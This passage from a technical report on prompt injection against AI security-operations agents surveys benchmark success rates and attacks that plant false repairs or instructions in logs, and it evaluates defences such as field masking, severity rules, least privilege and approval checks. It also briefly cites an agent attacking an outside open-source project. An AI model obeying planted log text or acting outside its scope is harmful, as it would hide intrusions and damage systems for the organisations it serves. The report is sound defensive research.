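If the 1,130 attacks are a fixed set, as the count suggests, they don't adapt to the model being tested. The 2.0% for Opus 5 would then measure resistance to existing attacks better than resistance to an attacker who studies Opus 5 and rewrites the attacks to suit it. GPT-Red is a harder test in that respect because OpenAI rewarded it for successful attacks during training. But Sol's 3.77% and 20.0% aren't comparable, because the first is an average over OpenAI's own tests and the second allows 15 attempts.

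The results for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting. The model resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a desktop, the attacker eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1%. In LogJack, the same model ran the exact planted command 8.8% of the time, so a good score in a coding test is weak evidence that an agent will be safe when it reads logs.

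Browser agents show the fastest improvement. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards took effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.5 also cut the attacker's success by more than four-fifths. Safeguards can evidently work well when a model's developer builds them for one setting, even though the general guardrails in LogJack failed.

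None of these figures comes from a SOC. The tests mainly measure whether a model follows an attacker's instructions, but a SOC agent can also fail by accepting a false account of events, as Gemini 4 did with some of Canale's cover stories.

The models that score best on resistance are commercial ones that run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, so using them also means sending logs there. Organisations that refuse to do this must choose among open-weight models, which include Llama 3.3, the easiest model to hijack in LogJack.

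### Masking everything a stranger typed

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to protect agents that repair systems. It finds every field that an outsider can fill and hides the contents from the agent, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious.

The setup takes place before the agent starts work:

1. A crawler lists the pages and forms on the company's site that accept input. Staff can add any that it misses.
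2. The tool sends a unique marker string to all of them, including in requests designed to cause errors.
3. It searches the logs, measurements and traces for the marker, and also looks for simple variations, such as an encoded copy. Wherever the marker turns up, a visitor's text could turn up too.
4. For each such entry, the tool makes a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. A language model writes the template when the entry is loosely structured, and the tool checks that it works.
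5. The tool marks the fields that contained the marker as untrusted.

When the agent later asks for a log, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with labels. For example, the agent might see "User#12 is not registered" even if someone had entered a paragraph of false repair advice as the username. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell when one user has caused 50 errors. Staff can still read the original log.

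AIOpsShield needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with it in place, none succeeded. In tests on ordinary faults with no attacker, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is the best result for any defence against planted telemetry, but the test favoured the defender. AIOpsShield uses the same crawler and request-sending tool as AIOpsDoom, so it was likely to find the fields AIOpsDoom would use. An attacker who finds a route the crawler missed could still get text past AIOpsShield. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that some entries may have too little structure for a template. AIOpsShield also can't stop text from other sources, such as a malicious tool.

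The fault tests also favoured masking, because they involved problems such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading what visitors typed. If a strange character in a customer's name crashed the program, the masked log would hide the cause.

### When the masked text is the evidence

Security work depends on text written by outsiders far more than fault diagnosis does. Masking would do little harm in the password spray from the start of this report. The agent would still see User#1 to User#400 failing to log in from one address, and a success for User#212, so it could recognise the pattern. But if an intruder puts a database attack in a web address, the agent would see only URL#16, with no sign of the attack. Masking would hide a malicious PowerShell command in the same way.

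*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) is the closest test of this problem, though it didn't test AIOpsShield. One of its defences removed instruction-like text from the evidence and gave the model a list of facts labelled by source. *StateFence* tested this defence on four models, with 64 poisoned cases per model for each task.

One task was to extract indicators of compromise (addresses, domains and other traces that identify an intrusion). With the text-removing defence, the models recovered 51–75% of the indicators. With no defence, three of the four recovered 97–99%, so for those models the defence reduced recovery more than the attack did. A version that copied possible indicators to a protected list before filtering the rest raised recovery to 94–98%.

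Removing suspicious text also made alert triage worse. The table shows how often each model gave a poisoned alert the wrong severity.

| Model | No defence | Text removal only | Severity rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 73.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 34.4% | 50.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 40.6% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

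Most of the protection came from the severity rule, which is ordinary software that overrides the model's answer when the evidence matches a pattern. For example, it rates an alert critical when there are signs of privileged account abuse, and high when there is an encoded PowerShell command on a finance computer. The rule works because arguments or instructions in planted text don't affect it.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote the rules by hand for scenarios like those in the test, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The error rates also include alerts that the model would have misjudged anyway. A separate count is meant to isolate the errors caused by the attack, but for Qwen with both defences it gives four errors in 64 cases, which is more than the total of three. The two counts may come from different runs. Only 12 further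 cases used text written to defeat the known rules, and only four of those involved triage.

Both experiments suggest dividing the work between conventional software and the agent. The software can extract addresses and file fingerprints from the original log, look them up, and recognise known attack patterns. The agent can then work with the results, and with masked text wherever the exact words don't matter. A rule can also set a minimum severity that the agent may raise but not lower. However, somebody has to write these rules and decide field by field what the agent may read, and the agent becomes less able to notice things that no rule describes.

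### Why fixed answers worked in one experiment and not another

A company can require the agent to answer in a fixed format. Two experiments seem to conflict on whether this helps. In Nakajima's test, the hiding attack succeeded in 0% to 12% of trials when the request specified a strict JSON format, and in up to 100% when the request was looser. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the model's answers, the best attacks still succeeded 33% of the time on labels and 38% on summaries.

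One difference is that Nakajima planted text to elicit a specific sentence, which had no obvious place in the JSON format, whereas Pandey and Bhujang planted text to elicit the label "benign", which was one of the permitted answers. A fixed format excludes answers that don't fit it, but an attacker can still succeed if one of the permitted answers serves their purpose.

Nakajima's strict request also included a checklist and a sample answer, either of which could have helped the model resist. Pandey and Bhujang restricted the answer format and changed nothing else, so their experiment better isolates the format's effect.

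Restricting the model to fixed labels apparently made one attack more effective. With tags and a warning, false claims of authority led the model to label 15% of malicious logs benign. Adding the fixed labels raised this to 33%, more than the margin of error can explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with few permitted answers defers more readily to the supposed administrator. They tested only one model, so the result may not generalise, but it is a good reason not to treat a fixed format as a defence against wrong verdicts.

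A fixed format is more useful for limiting actions. Gazani and colleagues' prototype accepts only four actions: blocking an address, deleting a file, killing a process and doing nothing. If planted text makes the model propose an arbitrary command, the output check should reject it. However, an attacker may only need the model to choose a permitted action, such as doing nothing or blocking the address of an important supplier. The prototype also uses the language model to check whether the action is on the list, although a line of ordinary code could do this without being influenced by planted text.

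The drawback is small. Analysts lose some free-form explanation, but the format can include a field for it. Gazani and colleagues' format also has a field for suspected injections, so the model can flag strange text in the evidence without breaking the format.

### Permissions and checks outside the model

The defences described so far try to keep the model from making a mistake. Least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, limits the damage when the model makes one anyway. Shah points out that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't run an attacker's code or grant the attacker more permissions, whatever instructions the planted text contains. Least privilege is the most dependable protection against hijacked actions because it doesn't rely on recognising the attack.

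Read-only access doesn't protect the agent's verdict, so a restricted Velociraptor role wouldn't stop Nakajima's hiding attack. The agent can still leak what it reads if it has a way to send data out. Staff must also carry out every containment themselves, so the company loses part of what it bought the agent for.

A company that wants the agent to act can put a policy check between the agent and the security product. Shah proposes a check that automatically approves read requests, sends requests that change something to a person for review, and blocks shell commands and changes to access permissions. He thinks such a check would have prevented most of the attacks in LogJack, but he didn't test one.

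A check is more reliable if the agent can't write commands at all and has to fill in a request with a named action and a named target. Suppose the agent asks to isolate a laptop. Before passing on the order, ordinary software could check that:

- the original alert names that laptop;
- the laptop isn't on a list of machines that only staff may isolate;
- the agent hasn't already isolated more than a set number of machines in the past hour.

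The software never reads the agent's explanation, so it can't be persuaded by it. The first check catches a machine name that planted text has changed, but it doesn't catch activity that an attacker has faked on a machine of their choice. The protected list could help in that case if it included backup servers and the responders' own accounts. The hourly limit caps the damage from a mistake the other checks miss, but it could also slow the response to a real, fast-spreading attack.

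Another possible rule is to require evidence from more than one source. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares' text-removing defence blocks high-risk actions unless the agent cites at least two sources. How well this works depends on what counts as a source, because an intruder can fill in two log fields as easily as one, and Santos-Grueiro's experiment showed how one planted phrase can pass for several independent findings. The rule should require at least one record that the suspected intruder couldn't have written.

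Other defences track where information came from. Microsoft's FIDES, mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, uses information-flow control to prevent indirect injection through fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Such systems generally label outside data as untrusted and restrict what the agent may do after reading it. For instance, an email assistant could still summarise a stranger's message but could no longer forward files. A SOC agent reads untrusted data in nearly every case, so a strict version of this rule would block nearly every containment action. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences based on expected behaviour don't carry over easily to open-ended work such as incident response.

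### What the approver needs to see

Human approval can stop a hijacked agent from acting, but it fails when the reviewer sees only the agent's explanation, which can be as convincing as the false diagnoses that AIOpsDoom produced.

Nakajima suggests that reviewers check whether the answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands, and stays within the expected scope. These checks would probably catch an agent that tried to run an intruder's program. They wouldn't catch Nakajima's hiding attack, because a correctly formatted report of no threat contains no commands and stays within scope.

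The approval screen should show the exact action and target, taken from the request itself, next to the original log lines. It should also mark which fields an outsider could have written. An analyst might then notice that the main reason for a repair is a paragraph in a username field. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend displaying the evidence, and want the model to cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. Reading those fields takes longer than reading a summary, so the company loses some of the time saving it bought the agent for.

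A company can save time by requiring approval only when a mistake would cause serious disruption. In the earlier invented example, reviewing 109 containment requests a day took about nine hours. If a tenth of those requests affected servers or senior staff, reviewing only those would take less than an hour. But at the same error rate, about 90 harmless targets a day would be contained without review.

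Closed alerts need a different kind of review because an agent doesn't request approval when it decides to take no action. Suppose analysts re-examine a random share s of the agent's closed alerts. If the agent wrongly closed m alerts, the chance that the analysts see at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. With a 5% sample, they would have a 5% chance of catching a single wrongly closed alert, and there would have to be 14 before the chance of catching at least one passed 50%. Random checks can show that an agent is unreliable, but they are a poor way to find a single intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang say that the agent's verdict on severe alerts should be only advice.

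### Actions to undo and accounts to trace

Some mistakes will get through, so it matters how easily staff can reverse them. If an agent isolates a laptop by mistake, it does less harm if the laptop is reconnected after an hour unless an analyst objects. Quarantining a suspicious file is safer than deleting it, though Gazani and colleagues' prototype permits deletion. However, automatic reconnection lets a real intruder back in if nobody reviews the case in time. Some harm also can't be reversed, such as the appointments a hospital misses while its booking system is disconnected.

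The agent should also have its own account. If it uses an analyst's account, investigators can't tell from the log which of them closed an alert, and staff can't disable the agent without locking out the analyst. A separate account makes the agent easier to investigate and stop, though it doesn't prevent an attack. It also gives staff another set of credentials to manage, and attackers could target the account if it is forgotten.

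A stricter arrangement uses two agents with different accounts. The first reads the evidence but can't act. The second can request containment, but it receives only fixed fields from the first, such as a machine name and a verdict, and never sees the original text. Instructions planted in the evidence therefore can't reach the second agent directly. A false verdict still can, so the second agent needs the same policy checks as a single agent would.

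### Which defence stops which harm

The ratings below are judgements based on these experiments and on how the defences work. Nobody has tested them all on one SOC agent.

| Defence | False verdict | Hijacked action | Hasty or out-of-scope action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Weak | Weak | None | Extra processing, possible loss of evidence |
| More resistant model | Partial | Good against plain orders | Unreliable | Price, logs may leave the company |
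| Masking | Good where the text isn't evidence | Good if no field is missed | None | Setup, loss of evidence |
| Fixed answer format | Weak | Partial | Weak | Less explanation |
| Restricted permissions | None | Strong | Strong | More work for staff |
| Policy check outside the model | Partial, through minimum severities | Strong for actions it covers | Good for actions it covers | Rules to write and maintain |
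| Approval with original evidence | Partial | Good | Good | Analysts' time, slower response |
| Reversible actions | None | Shortens the damage | Shortens the damage | Threats may return |
| Separate agent account | None | Easier to trace and stop | Easier to trace and stop | More credentials to manage |

The defences are weakest against false verdicts. A company can take away an agent's power to act, but an agent that triages alerts has to be able to call some of them harmless. The best protection is probably to keep conventional detection running alongside the agent, with its own alerts and with logs that the intruder can't write to. In Canale's full test, such alerts exposed both attacks that the model had dismissed.

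These defences also don't fix flaws in the software around the agent, such as the gateway that let strangers watch Microsoft's Azure agent. Fixing those flaws takes ordinary access checks and quick software updates. Until then, restricted permissions and short-lived keys limit what an attacker can do.

### Official guidance

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. SQL injection hides database commands in ordinary input, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands separate from data. Language models, the NCSC argues, have no such separation inside them. It asks organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, limit the model's actions with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and monitor for signs such as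 failed tool calls. It also warns against giving privileged tools to a model that processes outsiders' material. This warning applies to a SOC agent that both reads logs and isolates machines.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that proposed a project on identity and authorisation for AI agents but set no requirements. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control their access and record what they do.

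## Are these new vulnerabilities or old ones in a new place?

Security specialists disagree about whether the weaknesses in AI agents are new or are old flaws in a new product. An agent's maker can usually look up the fix for an old flaw, but the companies that run the agent may have to tolerate a new one for years.

Cisco's threat-research team, Talos, says the risks from agents are "not a new challenge". It recommends addressing them through threat modelling, working out in advance how somebody might attack a system and what damage would follow. It compares an agent to a new employee, who gets access only to what the job requires. A hijacked agent should then expose no more than a hijacked staff account would. In a security operations centre (SOC), this limit gives little protection, since an intruder with an analyst's account may already be able to close alerts and isolate machines.

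### Older flaws of the same kind

Four older cases are better evidence than the comparison with an employee. In each, a privileged program did harm because of input from someone with fewer privileges.

The confused deputy got its name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains that Tymshare's compiler (the program that turns a programmer's text into runnable software) had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

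Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and lets its holder use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. He has none for the billing file, so he can't give the compiler one, and the compiler doesn't have to judge whether his request is proper. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too.

The closest precedent for a SOC agent that isolates the wrong machine is a 2007 attack on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts, which read a server's login records and block any address with too many failures. Daniel Cid's *Log injection*, on dcid.me, shows how an outsider could choose whom they blocked. Cid connected to a server and, where his software should have announced its version, sent a copy of one of the server's error messages, naming an innocent address. The server correctly logged this as a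 bad version announcement, with Cid's text in quotation marks and his real address at the end. DenyHosts searched for the error message anywhere in the line, found it inside the quotation marks, and blocked the innocent address after five repeats. When Cid replaced the address with the word "all", DenyHosts blocked everyone.

To fix this, DenyHosts needed one more character in its search pattern, so that it would accept the message only if the line ended there. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy, who had reported similar attacks the year before, thought such fixes left the underlying problem in place. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Ormandy (2007) called the tools "fundamentally flawed" because strangers write much of the text the tools read. He advised ignoring the failed logins and making users choose better passwords, or at least reading the system's structured record of failed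 logins instead of free text. Cid (2007) replied that the developers of Fail2ban and DenyHosts had fixed the earlier flaws, and that he had got around the fixes by using a different log message. He agreed that every form of automated response carries serious risks.

Antivirus software has had a related problem with the files it scans. *How to Compromise Enterprise Endpoint* (Ormandy, 2016), written for Google's Project Zero, reported that a malicious file could take over a computer running Symantec or Norton products. The scanner unpacked compressed programs to inspect them and relied on the sizes stated in the file. False sizes made it write past the end of the memory it had reserved. On Windows, this code ran in the core of the operating system. The scanner examined files as they arrived, so an attacker could email one and the victim didn't need to open it.

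A year later, Project Zero found that a crafted file could also make Microsoft's malware scanner run an attacker's code. Microsoft released a patch two days after the discovery, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). Besides patching, the usual protection is to run the scanner in a sandbox, an isolated space with few permissions.

The fourth case is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Log4j replaced special expressions in the text it was recording with values it looked up elsewhere, and one kind of lookup could load code from a server the attacker chose. Goers (2021) announced in *CVE-2021-44228* that anyone who could get such an expression into a log message could run code on the machine.

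Log4j 2.15.0 switched the lookups off by default. Apache, which maintains the library, then found that this fix was incomplete in some configurations. Version 2.16.0 removed the feature altogether, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2021-44228*.

### Why the old repairs don't carry over

Programmers could identify exactly where each of those programs went wrong. DenyHosts parsed quoted text as a message from the server, and Log4j evaluated text supplied by a visitor. Apache could remove the lookups from Log4j because a logging library doesn't need to interpret what it records. A SOC agent has to interpret logs to do its job, so its developers can't fix it the same way.

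In the NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why the standard fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection. A parameterised query passes the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, but a language model receives both in one stream. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that it has no fix, unlike the classical confused deputy.

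He presents this as likely rather than proven, and developers could build a future model differently. But a company choosing an agent in 2026 can't buy one that reliably separates instructions from data.

AIOpsDoom, the attack on operations agents, works differently from traditional log injection, which Pasquini and colleagues explain abuses the format of a log. In traditional log injection, the attacker forges an extra entry, cuts one short, or inserts control characters that confuse the software reading it. Strict formatting and input cleaning prevent this. AIOpsDoom works without breaking the format. It places a false repair inside the username field, so every program that handles the entry can process it correctly, but a model that reads the field may treat it as true. For the same reason, Ormandy's structured login record would have stopped Cid's forged address but wouldn't necessarily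 stop a persuasive username.

Cisco Talos thinks that traditional rules allowing or denying actions may not be enough, because a language model may carry out the same task differently each time. But a rule that forbids the agent to isolate the backup server works even if the model is unpredictable. Rules fall short because no list of them can cover every harmful use of a permitted action, such as closing the wrong alert. Talos suggests that a person or a second model should judge the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. But a second model that reads the same planted text may be misled by it too.

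### Would the old fix remove the problem?

One way to decide whether an attack exploits a new vulnerability is to find the nearest older flaw and ask whether the attack would still work if that flaw's established fix were applied perfectly. The answers below are judgements based on how each attack works.

| Attack or failure | Nearest older flaw | Established fix | Would it remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
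| Strangers could watch Microsoft's Azure agent | Missing access check | Check that the visitor belongs to the agent's owner | Yes |
| Splunk's tool server wrote tokens to a log | Passwords in logs | Keep secrets out of logs | Yes |
| A bug bypassed a tool server's "read-only" limit | Unpatched software | Patch it, and use an account that can't write | Yes |
| An Amazon Q update contained a malicious prompt | Compromised software release | Narrow tokens, review before release | Yes, for that route |
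| Text about weapons makes the AI refuse to inspect a file | Scanner that passes files it couldn't read | Hold back files with no verdict | Yes, for getting the file through |
| A summary gives a false source address | Forged addresses in login logs | Read the address from its own field | Partly: the rest of the summary may still be false |
| A forensic agent runs an intruder's software on other machines | Confused deputy | A capability for one machine only | Partly: the agent can still hide evidence |
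| Hidden text in a phishing email misleads the filter | Hidden words that fool spam filters | Ignore text the recipient can't see | Partly: a visible false story remains |
| An agent isolates harmless machines by mistake | False alarms in automatic blockers | Exempt vital machines, keep blocks short | Partly: it limits the harm |
| Test agents attack outside companies | Unsafe programs on an open network | Cut off the network | Partly: a SOC agent needs live systems |
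| Faked activity gets an innocent machine isolated | Forged log messages | Stricter search pattern | No: the log entries are genuine |
| Planted text imitates the end of a log entry | Forged log entries | Mark special characters as content | No: the model may still misread them |
| A log contains a plausible false repair | Log injection | Strict formatting | No: the entry is well formed |
| Malware poses as a security product | Antivirus engine hijacked by a file | Patch and sandbox the scanner | No: the wrong verdict still leaves the sandbox |

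The five vulnerabilities that clearly pass are all weaknesses in the ordinary software and procedures around the model. The four that clearly fail concern what the agent concludes from its evidence.

The forensic agent falls in between. If it had only the capability to read files on the Windows machine under investigation, it couldn't start programs on the Linux machines, though it could still give a false report. But real intruders move between machines, so an agent following one will soon need more capabilities. If it can request them, somebody has to judge whether its reason is genuine or came from the intruder.

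An attack can fail the test and still be old. Cid mentioned in 2007 that attackers could make network defences block innocent addresses by faking traffic from them. Ormandy's solution was to avoid automatic blocking, which isn't an option for companies that want fast containment.

The result also depends on which older flaw is used for comparison. A plausible false repair reaches the agent much as log injection does, but it works by deception, like fraud. It doesn't exploit a software bug, and neither does a caller who claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee for a password. Companies teach staff to call back on a known number, and the same habit would help here if the agent had to confirm a repair with a source the visitor couldn't write to. If fraud is the precedent, the "no" in the table becomes "partly" rather than "yes", because fraud still works on people.

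A "yes" doesn't mean the flaw will disappear soon. David C notes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after another decade of break-ins. Microsoft's agent went on general sale in 2026 with a gateway that didn't check who owned what.

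### Who records the flaw

A flaw that passes the test usually fits the CVE catalogue well. The entry names a product and its affected versions, and a customer can search its machines for them. CVE numbers are issued by numbering authorities, many of which are software makers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority describes which vulnerabilities it covers. A maker that isn't an authority can ask MITRE, the issuer of last resort, for a number. If the maker is unwilling or can't be reached, the person who found the flaw can apply instead, but MITRE issues a number only if it accepts the claim as valid under the rules.

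Prompt injection also has an entry in MITRE's list of software weaknesses, CWE-1427, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows 29 CVE records that refer to it. One concerns a chat assistant for finding the causes of faults, which users could get to reveal its hidden instructions. Another concerns the software-development platform GitLab and gives exact version ranges, the oldest of which ends at 17.6.5. The official name of CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", follows the wording used for SQL injection and suggests that the input can be properly neutralised, which David C disputes.

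A false repair that GPT-4o accepts is harder to record, because the weakness isn't confined to one agent product and no later version can be listed as free of it. The CVE Board has discussed a draft playbook from its AI working group on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group emphasised that most problems lie in the applications rather than the models. On that view, an agent might get a CVE because it can install software based only on a log entry, even though the model couldn't get one for accepting the entry. That would at least make the response the duty of a company that can change something.

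Bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay for reports of flaws, make this distinction differently. Google excludes guardrail bypasses "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is", a rule Shah encountered with LogJack. He also reported the gap in Azure Prompt Shield to Microsoft. GitLab, by contrast, learned of its flaw through its bounty programme.

Google has a reasonable motive for not paying for every rewording that gets past a guardrail. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways, so the payments might never end. But a guardrail that misses nearly every attack inside a log has a more general fault than one that misses a particular wording. Excluding both kinds of failure from the reward gives researchers less reason to report the general fault privately, and customers may learn of it only when somebody publishes it.

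### Where OWASP's list puts these failures

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes widely used lists of security risks. In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released one for AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. Giskard (2025) gives the official names of its ten categories. Seven of them have a fairly close match among the attacks and failures described so far:

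| OWASP category | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text tells a forensic agent to report no threat |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The same agent uses Velociraptor to start an intruder's program |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A tool server holds an administrator key it doesn't need |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The imitation Postmark tool copies users' emails |
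| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | LogJack's texts get an agent to download and run code |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An engineer approves a false repair because the details are accurate |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Mythos 5 attacks a real open-source project |

The remaining categories are memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. They could plausibly occur in a SOC, but there appear to be no public examples of this.

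The categories describe what goes wrong, and they mix fixable flaws with unfixable ones. An administrator key that nobody needed and an agent that leaves its scope are both on the list, but only the first has a standard remedy. The list also has no obvious place for a cover story that leads an agent to a wrong verdict. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines goal hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path. A triage agent that accepts a false ticket number still has its original objective, so the case fits only if altering the "decision path" includes accepting any false claim. The Azure flaw also fits the list awkwardly, because the agent itself did nothing wrong.

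OWASP also keeps a separate list for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 the list ranked prompt injection first for the third time, despite relatively few recorded incidents. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, failure to clean a model's output fell from fifth place to tenth, and risks from what the model is allowed to do moved up. HackerDNA quotes the project's leaders as advising developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage instead. Cisco Talos, which calls the problem familiar, gives much the same advice as David C, who warns against treating it that way.

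How a company classifies an incident can still lead it to the wrong fix. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses the Amazon Q incident as its example of tool misuse, a category in which agents turned legitimate tools to "destructive outputs". The malicious code failed, but it had reached customers through a compromised release, so the incident was also a supply-chain attack. A company that classifies the incident as tool misuse will restrict what its coding agent can do. That is sensible, but only better control of the release process would have kept the code out of the update.
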